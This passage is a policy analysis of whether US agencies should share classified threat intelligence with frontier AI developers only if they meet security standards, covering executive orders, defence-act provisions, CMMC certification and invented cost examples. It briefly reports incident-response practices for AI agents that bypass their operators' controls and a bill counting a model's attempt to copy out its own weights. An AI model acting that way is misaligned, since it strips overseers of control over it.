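Section 4(c) does not require a company to have a minimum level of security before joining. The partnership is meant to improve security, so poor defences might be a reason for the agencies to want a developer as a partner. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) accordingly presents the partnerships as an offer to companies.

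The memorandum does contain security requirements, but they cover the AI systems that national security agencies use. CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* explains that agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their AI, though they can grant waivers for purposes that include sharing threat intelligence.

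The agencies can still be selective. Under the memorandum, a partnership "may" include threat intelligence, but companies have no enforceable right to it. An official could send the most sensitive reports only to the developers with the best security, but developers would have no published standard to work towards.

The 120 days ended on 3 October. By December the agencies did not appear to have published the terms of any partnership or a list of partners. The AI Security Center, which is responsible for NSA's part of the work, has been renamed because the President told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes intelligence-based collaboration with industry, but gives the centre's main task as promoting secure AI in national security systems and among defence contractors. OpenAI and Google, which have agreements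 to supply the military, fit that description easily. Larkfield, the invented developer with no government business, might have to rely on the memorandum's broader wording.

### Executive Order 14409

Three days before the memorandum, the President signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3(a) directs officials to create a classified benchmark that measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director uses it to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials can share the assessments with developers "as appropriate".

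These assessments cover a model's abilities rather than who wants to steal it, so they are not quite threat information. They could still help a developer decide which models to protect most carefully. Anyone who received classified results would have to meet the usual handling conditions, but the order adds no requirement for the rest of the company.

Section 3(b) sets up a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets the threshold. It can also give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with the officials to choose those partners.

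This access comes with security terms that protect the developer's model while the government has it. They cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risks, intellectual property and the use of the model. A company-wide condition would instead require the developer to prove its own security before the government shared anything. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing of new models.

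The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse through which AI companies and infrastructure operators can voluntarily help the government find software flaws and distribute fixes. A developer can install a fix without knowing how anyone discovered the flaw, so much of this work should not require sharing classified information.

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The administration still had not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the government has asked participants to improve their own security, which the published order does not require.

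Officials' statements in late August and early October suggest they still preferred cooperation. The NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not name the companies in the testing programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, warned against overregulation and called for closer work with industry (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*).

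Quick sharing depends on agencies that know how to work with companies. CISA runs several of the existing programmes, but Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the agency had no visible part in the government's newest AI security project. Developers could end up dealing with officials who have less experience warning private companies.

In October, CISA joined the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology in publishing ten practices for incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls during training or testing. The practices include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, confirming containment, and notifying the government. All ten are voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

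The closest thing to an outside check is in the accord that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed with the White House in September. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* reported that they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, and to set minimum internal controls by the end of January. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. The companies' reported commitments do not make access to threat information depend on what the auditors find.

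### Tearlines instead of clearances

An agency can avoid the argument about conditions by releasing an unclassified tearline, a version of the report with the sensitive details removed. A thief would learn little that mattered from it, so the agency does not need to clear anyone, approve a safe or inspect the developer's network. The agency can send the same text to 50 companies in a day, whereas a first Secret clearance usually takes months.

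The people who run the developer's systems can also read the tearline. At Larkfield, the Indian engineer in charge of storing the weights could see it and search his own records that afternoon.

But the missing details may be the ones that make a warning useful. A classified report might show that a foreign service has paid a particular technician, who works for a cooling contractor, to plug a device into one of Larkfield's servers on 14 March. Because very few people could know that, the tearline might be limited to a warning that foreign services are using maintenance contractors to get into AI data centres. With the full report, Larkfield could stop the technician at the door instead of searching every contractor's bag for a year.

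| Form of sharing | Who can receive it | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report in a government room | Cleared staff with a need-to-know | Readers get the detail and can question the analysts | They can explain little of it to their colleagues |
| One-time read-on | A person officials select for a single secret | It can help a company make an urgent decision | The person has no continuing access |
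| Unclassified tearline | Anyone the agency chooses, including foreign staff | A whole security team can use it at once | It may leave out the target, the timing and the evidence |

Removing the evidence also makes a warning easier to ignore. An executive who reads that "a foreign state" is interested in AI companies cannot tell whether this comes from an intercepted order or an analyst's guess, so she may hesitate to spend tens of millions of dollars on new defences. A colleague with a security clearance who had seen the full report could tell her that he found it convincing, but he would not be allowed to explain why.

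The advice in public warnings can be very general. In June 2026 the intelligence services of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that AI models capable of serious hacking were months away from wide availability. The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots* notes that the agencies mainly repeated familiar advice to install updates faster and control who has access. Every developer could read the warning without meeting any condition, but it was no substitute for learning that a particular group was trying to break in.

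Agencies can also use classified information to help a developer without revealing it. CSET describes government laboratories using classified data to test whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A developer could learn that its model had failed and improve its safeguards without seeing the data. This works less well for espionage, because the developer usually has to know something about a spy to catch him.

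A government that wants to share quickly would probably use tearlines for most warnings and clearances for the few people who decide how a company responds to the worst ones. CSET accepts that some intelligence will be too sensitive to share at all. That may include some of the reports a developer would value most, and dropping the company-wide condition would not release them.

### Developers that do not improve

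The main objection to voluntary sharing is that it could leave the worst-protected developers no more secure. A company that does not want officials looking at its systems can decline to join, and one that joins can read every report and still keep its model weights on researchers' laptops. Section 4(c) of the memorandum offers help with data-centre security as well as threat intelligence, but it does not require a developer to accept both. Mitch and colleagues expected voluntary collaboration to achieve less security than any of the other three models they studied.

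Quick sharing might still prompt some improvement in security. A chief executive who learns that a foreign service has tried to recruit three of her engineers may tighten security without being told to. The memorandum's offer of help with vetting and data centres would also make the work cheaper. But neither the warning nor the offer helps if she decides a new model matters more, and a theft from her company could hurt people who had no say in that decision.

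A company-wide condition would not influence the most reluctant developers either, because a company that turns down free intelligence is unlikely to rebuild its systems to qualify for it. The condition could only change the behaviour of developers that want the reports, fall short of the standard and can afford to meet it. To improve security at other developers, a government would have to require it directly.

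## The case for setting security duties by law or procurement instead

The theft of a frontier model may hurt outsiders more than the developer. The company loses an expensive asset, but a criminal who uses the model to break into a hospital's computers harms patients who never dealt with the company. The third view holds that a government should therefore require developers by law to secure their models, or refuse to buy from those that don't, rather than leave this protection optional. The government should share threat information because doing so helps, without making security practices a condition.

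Mitch and colleagues explain that a company left alone might spend too little on security because it pays the whole cost of better defences but suffers only part of the damage from a theft. Competition makes this worse, since a developer that slows down to improve its security may fall behind one that doesn't. A rule that binds every developer removes that disadvantage, but a security condition on receiving classified reports does not, because a rival can turn down the reports and keep its costs low.

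The case against intervening is that the leading developers have money and experts, and already want to protect their property. Strict rules could also shut out small companies, and could slow American developers while their Chinese competitors face no similar rules.

### Evidence from other industries

To see how security rules work in practice, Mitch and colleagues examined the American regimes for nuclear plants, chemical plants, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, classified contracts, defence contractors' unclassified data and cloud services for federal agencies. (They count seven regimes but list these eight.) They also reviewed academic, official and industry literature, and held 17 interviews between January and March 2025 with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. A new administration had just taken office, and some officials were reluctant to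 talk. Few interviewees worked at AI companies at the time.

The cases show what happens when one of the study's four elements (a capable lead organisation, clear requirements, checks and enforcement) is weak.

After a blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, the electricity industry set up a lead organisation to run voluntary reliability standards. It had no legal power, and some companies did not fully follow the standards. Congress made them enforceable in 2005, after an even larger blackout. Health regulators had legal power but too few staff to use it. Between 2010 and 2023 the number of investigators enforcing the rules on health records fell by 30 per cent, while reported incidents rose sharply.

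Requirements can also become outdated. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants. The Defense Department at first let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity instead of checking it itself, and auditors found in 2019 that some had not even set up multifactor authentication.

Regulators in these industries seldom punish anyone. They usually give a company time to fix a problem and reserve fines for serious or repeated violations, but the company knows it could be fined.

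### Four models for AI developers

Under the first of the study's four models, Congress would pass a statute turning an existing Commerce Department office into an AI Safety and Security Institute, with power over developers based on how much computing they use in training. Developers that use more than 10^26 operations, the diffusion rule's threshold for controlling model weights, would have to defend themselves against nation-states, undergo regular audits and let government testers attack their systems. The target would be roughly SL3 to SL4 on RAND's scale.

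The developer would have to report a significant incident within 72 hours. If it failed an audit, it would get a deadline to fix the problem, perhaps 30 days for a critical one. After that, the institute could halt the developer's training runs and impose fines, which might start at $10 million for the worst violations and grow daily. Smaller developers would have lighter duties, but even those training models with fewer than 10^23 operations would have to register their models and meet a baseline standard.

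Under the second model, federal agencies would use AI only from developers with a security authorisation. Under the third, an industry consortium would set standards, accredit outside auditors and publish the names of members that failed. The fourth relies on self-regulation. The government would help to write technical standards, share intelligence, test developers' defences and vet their staff, but meeting the standards would be voluntary.

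| Model | Developers it would cover | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by statute | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Those whose models federal agencies use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Those that join | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
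| Self-regulation with government help | Those that choose to work with the government | Low | Low | High |

These ratings are the judgements of Mitch and colleagues, who found too little public data on companies' security to say which kinds of regime protect best. Nobody has tried any of the first three models on AI developers. The ratings are also not entirely consistent, since elsewhere in the study the researchers call the burden of industry certification moderate. The order is still plausible, because a law that binds every high-risk developer will cover more of them than a scheme they can decline. The top ratings assume that Congress passes the law and that the new institute can hire people who understand AI security, which the researchers treat as doubtful.

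### Intelligence as help or as a reward

In the fourth model, an agency sends a developer threat reports because the developer can use them, and the developer doesn't have to earn them. If access depended on good security, the agency would have to build most of a compliance regime. The result would resemble the second model, with classified reports in place of federal contracts. Developers would lose the fourth model's main attraction, its freedom from burdens. The government would gain some influence over their security if they wanted the reports badly enough.

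Mitch and colleagues point out that withdrawing a privilege works only when companies value it more than the cost of compliance. A nuclear operator cannot run a plant without its licence, so it complies. A company that finds the rules for classified work too burdensome can give up the work, unless it depends on government contracts. A developer could likewise give up threat reports if it found the security conditions too burdensome.

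The cases also suggest that governments have made security a condition of access to protect their own information, as with classified contracts, and have imposed duties directly where a failure could endanger the public, as at chemical plants and reactors. Requiring company-wide security in exchange for intelligence would use a condition of access to protect the public. The study includes no example of that working, though this doesn't prove it would fail.

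Separating security duties from threat sharing would help Larkfield, the invented developer with model weights on its researchers' laptops. Under a statute, a regulator could fine the company for the laptops and an intelligence agency could still warn it about a forged email. If sharing depended on security practices, the finding about the laptops might prevent that warning. The statute would also require Larkfield to report a break-in whether or not it expected to lose its briefings as a result, although the company might still try to hide one.

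*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes combining security duties with government help. Developers would first tell the government how they protect their training systems and weights, and the requirements would become stricter as models became more capable. Companies might need advice and support from intelligence and security agencies to reach SL4 or SL5. The incentive to comply would be access to advanced chips, since a developer that refused oversight could not accumulate enough of them for a frontier training run. Losing that access would be far more serious than missing a threat briefing. The diffusion rule might have tested a similar incentive if the government had enforced it.

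### Buying only from secure developers

A government can use procurement to require security without regulating the whole industry. An agency writes a standard into its contracts, and a developer that wants a contract has to meet it.

The version that Mitch and colleagues describe would not need a new statute. The White House budget office would set the policy, and FedRAMP, the programme that already approves cloud services for federal agencies, would run it. Officials would first decide how sensitive the model's work was. The developer would then submit a security plan and hire an accredited assessor to test its defences. If it passed, it would receive an authorisation for perhaps two years, during which it would have to scan its systems, report incidents and accept further audits. Officials could suspend or revoke the authorisation if the developer did not fix its problems.

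The standard would rise with the sensitivity of the data. A model that handled personnel records would need between SL1 and SL3, one used for law enforcement data would need SL4, and one that analysed Secret or Top Secret material would need SL5. If no developer can meet SL5 yet, applying the top tier strictly could leave the government with no one to buy such a model from.

Such a scheme would fill a gap. Federal agencies can use some frontier models through approved cloud services. The cloud service must meet the government's security standard, but the developer does not have to apply all the same controls to the systems on which it builds the model. An agency's questions to the model may therefore be better protected than the original copy of the weights.

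### Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act

Congress has already chosen procurement for AI that the military buys. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which took effect on 18 December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for AI (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The Secretary must then change the department's purchasing rules, or take similar action, so that contractors have to follow the framework. Ferraro, Growley and colleagues (2026), in *CMMC for AI?*, call this "an important first". Where feasible, the framework must build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the department's existing scheme for checking contractors' cybersecurity.

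Beyond the handling of government data, the section covers the AI systems the department acquires and the components used to develop them, including source code, training data, methods and model weights. The requirements must be proportionate to the national security or foreign policy risk of the technology being stolen or tampered with. The strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's term for computers used in work such as intelligence and military command. A developer that met these requirements would already meet much of a company-wide security condition. Its other customers could also benefit if it served them from the same secured weights.

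But the section applies only to companies that develop, deploy, store or host such AI under an agreement with the Defense Department. It also appears to exclude models that developers keep for their own use, because the department has not acquired them. Some writers consider those models the most important to protect. The Secretary must weigh any requirement against how much it would slow AI development. The section sets no deadline for the framework or the new purchasing rules, only for an update to Congress, which was due in mid-June 2026.

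Two other provisions are weaker. According to Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025), section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on threats to military AI, such as tampering and data leaks. Section 6601 has the National Security Agency's AI centre write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by states, according to Lawfare. The guidance could reach developers that sell nothing to the military, but they could ignore it. An agency that wanted to make intelligence-sharing conditional on security could borrow from the guidance or the section 1513 framework instead of writing its own standard from scratch.

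The proposals that followed in 2026 did not extend these duties to the rest of the industry. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee's text for the next defence act, has its own section 1513, but that section concerns autonomous weapons and AI that influences the use of force. The text would also create a programme for reporting AI incidents within the Defense Department and a framework for putting new models into service faster.

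In June 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill that deals more directly with theft. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "covered incident" to include the theft of model weights, attempts by foreign adversaries to obtain a developer's secrets through its staff, and a model's attempt to copy its own weights out. But the bill again defines contractors as only those companies that supply the Defense Department.

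### Slow laws and narrow contracts

Opponents of this approach can accept that a statute would do the most for security but object that developers need protection now. The electricity industry waited 40 years between its first great blackout and enforceable standards, and Congress acted only after another blackout. A law on AI security might similarly have to wait for a highly visible theft. It would then need detailed rules, which usually require cost estimates and public comment. The law might also lapse. Congress let the legal authority for the chemical-plant programme expire in 2023, so CISA can no longer enforce it.

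Procurement is faster, but it misses developers that sell nothing to the government and can deter smaller ones that might otherwise have done so. Mitch and colleagues report that many start-ups with fewer than 50 employees told earlier researchers that the security rules for defence work were a serious barrier. An agency that badly wants a product may also use it before it is approved, as some agencies did with cloud services when FedRAMP fell behind on approvals.

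A sharing condition could start sooner than a statute or a procurement scheme. Agencies already decide who sees their secrets, so one of them could try the condition with a few developers without waiting for Congress. All three approaches would need a standard for protecting model weights and assessors to apply it, so the condition would mainly save the time Congress would take.

The condition would also apply to some developers that procurement does not cover. Section 1513 does not affect Larkfield, which has no defence contracts. But Larkfield's head of security wants to keep classified reports at the office, so an agency could require the company to fix its laptops first.

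## Would access to classified threat information change what developers do?

Larkfield could refuse. It would fix its laptops for the sake of the reports only if they were worth more to it than the work would cost. But better security also makes an expensive theft less likely, so some of the work would pay for itself. The comparison therefore needs three quantities:

- V is what access is worth to the developer each year, beyond the warnings it would get anyway.
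- C is the yearly cost of the extra security that the condition requires.
- S is what the developer itself gains each year from that extra security.

The condition changes the developer's behaviour only if

0 < C − S < V

If C − S is below zero, the developer would profit from the security even without the reports, so the condition only rewards it for something it already had reason to do. If C − S is greater than V, the developer is better off turning the reports down.

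### Two invented developers

Brackwell, another invented developer, has a model as good as Larkfield's but sells it to the Defense Department. Suppose a theft of model weights would cost either company $400 million, and classified reports would lower the annual chance of theft by one percentage point. Access is then worth $4 million a year to each company.

An agency asks for security at about SL4, which costs $30 million a year and lowers the chance of theft by three percentage points. Brackwell's defence contracts already require it to spend $24 million of that. The remaining $6 million would protect models it uses only internally and lower its chance of theft by one percentage point.

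| Invented figures, $ million a year | Larkfield (no defence sales) | Brackwell (defence supplier) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of access (V) | 4 | 4 |
| Cost of the extra security (C) | 30 | 6 |
| Developer's own gain from it (S) | 12 | 4 |
| Net cost (C − S) | 18 | 2 |
| Decision | Refuses | Complies |

Brackwell complies, but its contracts already required most of what the agency wanted, so the condition adds only the rest. Larkfield would accept only if the reports cut its risk by more than 4.5 points a year, which would make them more useful than the security upgrade itself.

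The agency might do better with a lower standard. Suppose moving the weights off laptops and monitoring their use would cost Larkfield $10 million a year and cut its risk by two points. The net cost would be $2 million, and Larkfield would accept.

Google and Microsoft already take part in classified intelligence-sharing, according to Mitch and colleagues, so they have part of what the agency would offer. For them, V is only the value of anything new, unless the government is prepared to take away what they already receive.

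### The Pentagon's trial of classified signatures

The best evidence on this question comes from a Defense Department pilot that began in 2011 and led to the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services program. Internet carriers used classified signatures from the NSA to protect the networks of defence contractors, including Lockheed Martin. Carnegie Mellon University evaluated the pilot for the Pentagon, which gave the study to Congress in January 2012 but did not publish it.

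According to Benton Institute's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds*, a summary of press coverage, the signatures were "stale when deployed" in the early stages and in many cases did not stop any intrusion that the companies could not have blocked themselves. Without the study, it is hard to say how many detections came from data the firms lacked, which is the number that would be most informative about V.

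Pentagon officials, who were defending their own department's programme, were more positive. While the pilot was running, Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn said it appeared to be cost-effective, according to Dark Reading's *DOD expanding contractor cybersecurity program*. After the evaluation, another official claimed only "some additional measure of protection" and said the pilot was not "bulletproof", according to Raw Story's *Decision on expanding cyber defense program due in March* (2012).

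The researchers also found that the signatures could particularly help companies with less mature defences. This supports the objection that a company-wide condition would favour the developers that need help least, since a developer that already meets the standard may have little use for another list of hostile addresses.

The pilot can't settle the question for AI developers. It tested technical signatures, whereas a warning that a state has decided to steal model weights might stay useful for years.

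### What the inspectors general found

CISA closed Enhanced Cybersecurity Services based on its own judgement that the service was not worth its cost, and later shared that judgement when auditors asked. The DHS Office of Inspector General examined 30 of the classified indicators from 2023, but only to check whether they were classified correctly, not whether they had stopped any attacks.

The programme was always small. CISA shared 673 classified indicators outside the federal government in 2017 and nearly 2,000 in 2018, according to an earlier audit, DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020). That year, CISA shared more than 400,000 unclassified indicators with private entities through Automated Indicator Sharing.

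For the 2020 audit, the inspector general asked ten federal agencies and seven private organisations what they thought of the unclassified system. Eleven of the 17, including six of the seven private ones, said the indicators lacked the background needed to decide what to do. Six had to add information from other suppliers. Five called the system effective or helpful, and only one of those was private. The sample is small, but the inspector general had made a similar criticism in 2017.

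Classification may partly explain why these participants lacked context. CISA's analysts removed classified details from some indicators by hand before releasing them, and the background to those indicators could remain secret. A developer with cleared staff might therefore get the missing context. But the auditors' examples of missing context included domain names and network addresses, which are often unclassified, so some of the data may just have been poor.

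Only two of 188 participants shared indicators with CISA in 2017, and nine of 252 did in 2018. DHS OIG (2022) again found limited progress on quality in 2019 and 2020.

Membership in the free system fell after 2020, which suggests that many participants put a low value on it, but the auditors also blamed CISA's weak efforts to recruit and keep members. For the 2025 audit, the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views and only ten replied, all of them private. They said the system was useful, but satisfied users may have been more willing to answer. CISA officials said participants had more trouble picking out the indicators relevant to their sector than dealing with the number of indicators.

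The Defense Department's programme for contractors gives a similarly mixed picture. Most eligible companies had not joined by 2024, yet ineligible ones kept applying.

The government also shares few classified indicators with companies, so it has little to withhold. The Departments of Defense, Energy and the Treasury and ODNI shared none with private companies in 2023 and 2024, according to IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), a review by the inspectors general of several departments and the intelligence community. Parts of the Justice Department shared some or briefed cleared partners. The FBI approved or began processing only 31 clearances for this purpose over the two years. An agency that wanted to use access as an incentive would first have to regularly share reports that developers would not want to lose.

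### Strategic warnings

Developers have asked for more than technical indicators. An industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too much tactical data, which companies can often get themselves, and too few assessments that could guide executives. The researchers also report a complaint that official information is sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on. They cite an industry interview from the same day, 12 March 2025, so both criticisms could come from one person. The criticisms fit with a 2019 Ponemon Institute survey, also cited in the study, in which no more than 18 per cent of respondents named a government programme as their main source of threat information.

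A good strategic assessment might be far more useful than the indicators in these programmes, but the government may not know enough yet to write one. Mitch and colleagues suggest reviewing the list of priorities that guides American intelligence collection, to make sure threats to AI developers rank high enough.

A developer has to decide whether to pay for better security before it knows what the classified reports say. An agency can't show it a sample without giving away some of the withheld information. Larkfield's chief executive might value the reports at $4 million a year, then read the first one and realise she would have paid $20 million.

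A strategic warning can also change how much she thinks her own security is worth. Suppose a briefing convinces her that the SL4 measures would cut the risk of theft by eight percentage points a year instead of three. S rises to $32 million, above the $30 million cost, so Larkfield would make the improvements without any condition. The agency would then have achieved more by sharing the report first. A briefing that made the threat sound less serious than she had feared could have the opposite effect.

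### A larger package of benefits

An agency could offer other help along with the reports. Mitch and colleagues propose that the NSA and CISA attack developers' systems to find weaknesses, and that the government help vet developers' employees, as it already does for transport workers. They also suggest government funding and trials for technologies that protect a model's weights while it is running.

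Such a package would both raise the value of access and lower the cost of qualifying. Suppose Larkfield valued the vetting and the test attacks at $9 million a year, and technical support reduced the cost of SL4 from $30 million to $24 million. The whole package would then be worth $13 million to Larkfield, slightly more than the $12 million net cost of qualifying, so Larkfield would accept.

Vetting job applicants may be the most persuasive part of the offer. Larkfield can hire a private firm to test its network by attacking it, but no private firm can check applicants against intelligence files. People have applied to Anthropic under false identities, which gives developers a reason to want this help.

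But a developer needs much of the package to qualify for it. Larkfield needs test attacks to find the weaknesses it has to fix, so it makes little sense to withhold them until those weaknesses are fixed. The agency could provide testing and technical support at the start, in return for a promise to reach the standard by a set date, and withhold only the vetting and the classified reports. Even then, it would have to withhold help that the June 2026 presidential memorandum lets agencies offer without such a condition.

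The government would also need enough staff to deliver what it promised. In 2017 and 2018, CISA had nobody working full-time on Automated Indicator Sharing, according to the DHS inspector general. The programme's manager spent half her time on it in 2017 and a fifth in 2018. If the promised testers took a year to arrive, Larkfield would have paid for its security upgrade and received little in return.

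### What happens when a developer refuses

If Larkfield turns down the condition, it will probably miss the attacks that are hardest to detect from inside the company. Its own records might show an intruder copying files, but they would not show that a foreign intelligence service had offered an engineer money or that a new investor was acting for a foreign government. An intelligence agency might learn of either by spying on the foreign government involved.

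Besides harming Larkfield, hackers who stole its model could use it against outsiders and try the same methods on other developers. If Larkfield also told the agency less, the agency's warnings to those developers would be less complete.

Suppose a theft would cost Larkfield $400 million and outsiders $2 billion. If the reports would have lowered the annual chance of theft by one percentage point, withholding them costs $24 million a year on average. Larkfield bears only $4 million of this, so it considers only a sixth of the harm when making its decision.

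The condition might still be worth the risk if enough developers complied. Sharing without conditions cuts Larkfield's risk by one point. If Larkfield reached SL4 and also received the reports, its risk would fall by four points, assuming the two effects add. On these figures, the condition reduces expected harm only if Larkfield's chance of complying is above one in four. That chance would have to be higher if Larkfield took two years to reach the standard and received no warnings in the meantime.

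A federal agency has already done something similar to withholding. It had supplied about nine million indicators to Automated Indicator Sharing, but by 2022 it had stopped because of security concerns about moving its information into the system. The number of indicators shared fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, largely for this reason, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*. The other participants lost the data whether or not their security was good. The agency may have been right to worry, and the drop does not prove that more attacks succeeded.

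An agency could reduce the harm by exempting urgent warnings from the condition. It would tell any developer about a direct threat, such as a planned break-in or a bribed employee, and share other reports only with developers that met the standard. The FBI already has a way to do this quickly. In some operations, it gives people in private companies short-term access to classified information after a shortened background check, according to IC OIG.

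But a developer will probably value those urgent warnings most. If they account for $3 million of the $4 million that access is worth to Brackwell, only $1 million remains as a reason to comply. That is less than the $2 million net cost of the remaining security work, so Brackwell would now refuse as well.

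## Can a developer's security be verified?

If Larkfield accepts the condition and tells the agency that it has reached SL3, someone has to decide whether to believe it. The agency would need a written standard that defines SL3 as a set of checkable requirements, and an assessor with the skill to check them and permission to inspect the relevant systems. It would also have to decide how much a developer can get wrong and still pass, how long a pass lasts, and what happens to a developer that fails.

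The Defense Department has been working on these problems for its contractors since 2020, and its experience is useful. But the department started with a finished standard, and an agency checking how well developers protect model weights would have to write part of the standard first.

### Gaps in the written standard

Mitch and colleagues took the 126 measures at SL2, SL3 and SL4 on RAND's scale and looked for each in five existing documents. These were the main catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an international standard for information security, CISA's performance goals, the NSA's 2024 guidance on deploying AI systems, and the payment-card industry's rules. Several measures had no detailed standard in any of them. The gaps that the researchers considered most critical include:

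- monitoring how people and software interact with the weights
- vetting investors and others in positions of influence
- simulated theft, in which software or a team of testers tries to smuggle the weights out
- decoy systems that reveal an intruder, and monitoring tools that most employees cannot reach
- four independent layers of security
- putting the prevention of leaks ahead of the company's other goals

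Without a detailed standard, two competent assessors could disagree about the same company. One might count a door badge and a computer password as independent layers, while the other might object that the same administrator issues both. The last item on the list is even harder to assess because it concerns the company's priorities, which an assessor can only infer.

In the abandoned AI diffusion rule, officials reused the foreign-ownership test for cleared contractors. An agency could fill one of the gaps by applying the same test to a developer's investors.

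Developers have picked their own standards. Mitch and colleagues reviewed the security frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft published, and found references to NIST's catalogue, an accountants' standard for service companies, RAND's security levels, the NSA's guidance and others. Each may be a reasonable choice, but an agency could not easily compare one company's claims with another's.

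The researchers want NIST to write a common standard with the industry's help. NIST usually works slowly and by consensus, so it has started a pilot project to publish drafts of AI standards sooner. A hurried draft could commit everyone to a method before anyone knows whether it is the best one.

The ten practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 concern AI agents that bypass their operators' controls, and do not define the requirements for SL3 or SL4. Congress has ordered two documents that could come closer to doing so: the NSA's guidance on protecting advanced AI from states, and the Defense Department's security framework under section 1513 of the 2026 defence act. An agency unwilling to wait for either could start from RAND's list and write its own tests for the missing items.

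### How the Defense Department certifies contractors

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the closest large-scale test of this kind of verification. The Department of Defense created it after its Inspector General reported in 2019 that contractors were not consistently following security rules already in their contracts. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes three levels, based on the sensitivity of the government information a company handles.

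| Level | Information the company handles | Requirements | Who checks, under the full programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information about a federal contract | 15 basic ones | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information, such as technical drawings | The 110 in NIST's Special Publication 800-171 | An accredited outside firm every three years, or the company itself for some contracts |
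| 3 | The most critical controlled information | The same 110, plus 24 aimed at persistent and capable attackers | Government assessors, every three years |

At Levels 2 and 3 the company must also affirm each year that it still complies.

Under the programme's rules, in 32 CFR Part 170, a company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each of the 110 requirements it has not met, depending on how serious the failure is. A company that scores at least 88 can receive a conditional status and then has 180 days to meet the rest. If it misses the deadline, the status expires.

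The score alone is not enough for even the conditional status. The company must first meet every requirement worth more than one point, with a narrow exception for encryption, and a few of the one-point requirements. It can postpone the rest.

Brackwell, the invented developer that sells to the Defense Department, keeps some of the department's technical drawings on its office network. An assessor finds these failures:

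| Finding at Brackwell | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Administrators and remote staff log in with a second factor, but ordinary office staff do not | 3 |
| Nobody regularly scans the network for known software flaws | 5 |
| Ten minor failures, such as screens that do not lock when idle | 10 |

Brackwell scores 92, which is above 88, but it gets no status until it fixes the logins and starts scanning. Those repairs raise its score to 100 and earn it a conditional status. It then has 180 days to fix the ten minor failures.

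An agency could borrow this arrangement for a sharing programme. Keeping weights on laptops, as Larkfield does, would be a five-point failure that the developer had to fix first, while an out-of-date visitor log could be corrected later. Someone would have to decide which group each of RAND's measures belongs in.

The scope of the assessment is harder to reuse, because the certificate covers systems that handle the government's information. The federal definition of controlled information, which GAO quotes, excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems and did not receive from the government or create for it. Brackwell's weights are mostly its own work, so the servers that hold them could fall outside the assessment. The company could then score 110 even if its researchers were taking copies of its newest model home.

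A company-wide condition would have to cover every system that could give someone access to the weights, which requires a list of the models. In *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Bearman argues that developers should keep such an inventory. Besides the models it sells, a developer may have versions without safeguards, versions that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, and models that help run its infrastructure. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 sorts its internal models into groups by name instead of listing each version. An assessor with only a list of groups might inspect the best-known model and never learn of a copy with its safeguards removed.

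### Few certificates, then a pause

By December 2025 the programme had 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors, according to GAO. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported that the number of firms had reached 103 by May. *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* (Smith, 2026) put the number of contractors needing Level 2 certification at about 80,000. If each needed an outside assessment every three years, each certified assessor would have to take part in at least 42 a year on average.

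Most counts of the companies that had passed come from firms that sell help with compliance. Pacific CMMC Intelligence reported 1,042 in February 2026, including those with conditional status. The figures in Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification* amount to about 1.4 per cent.

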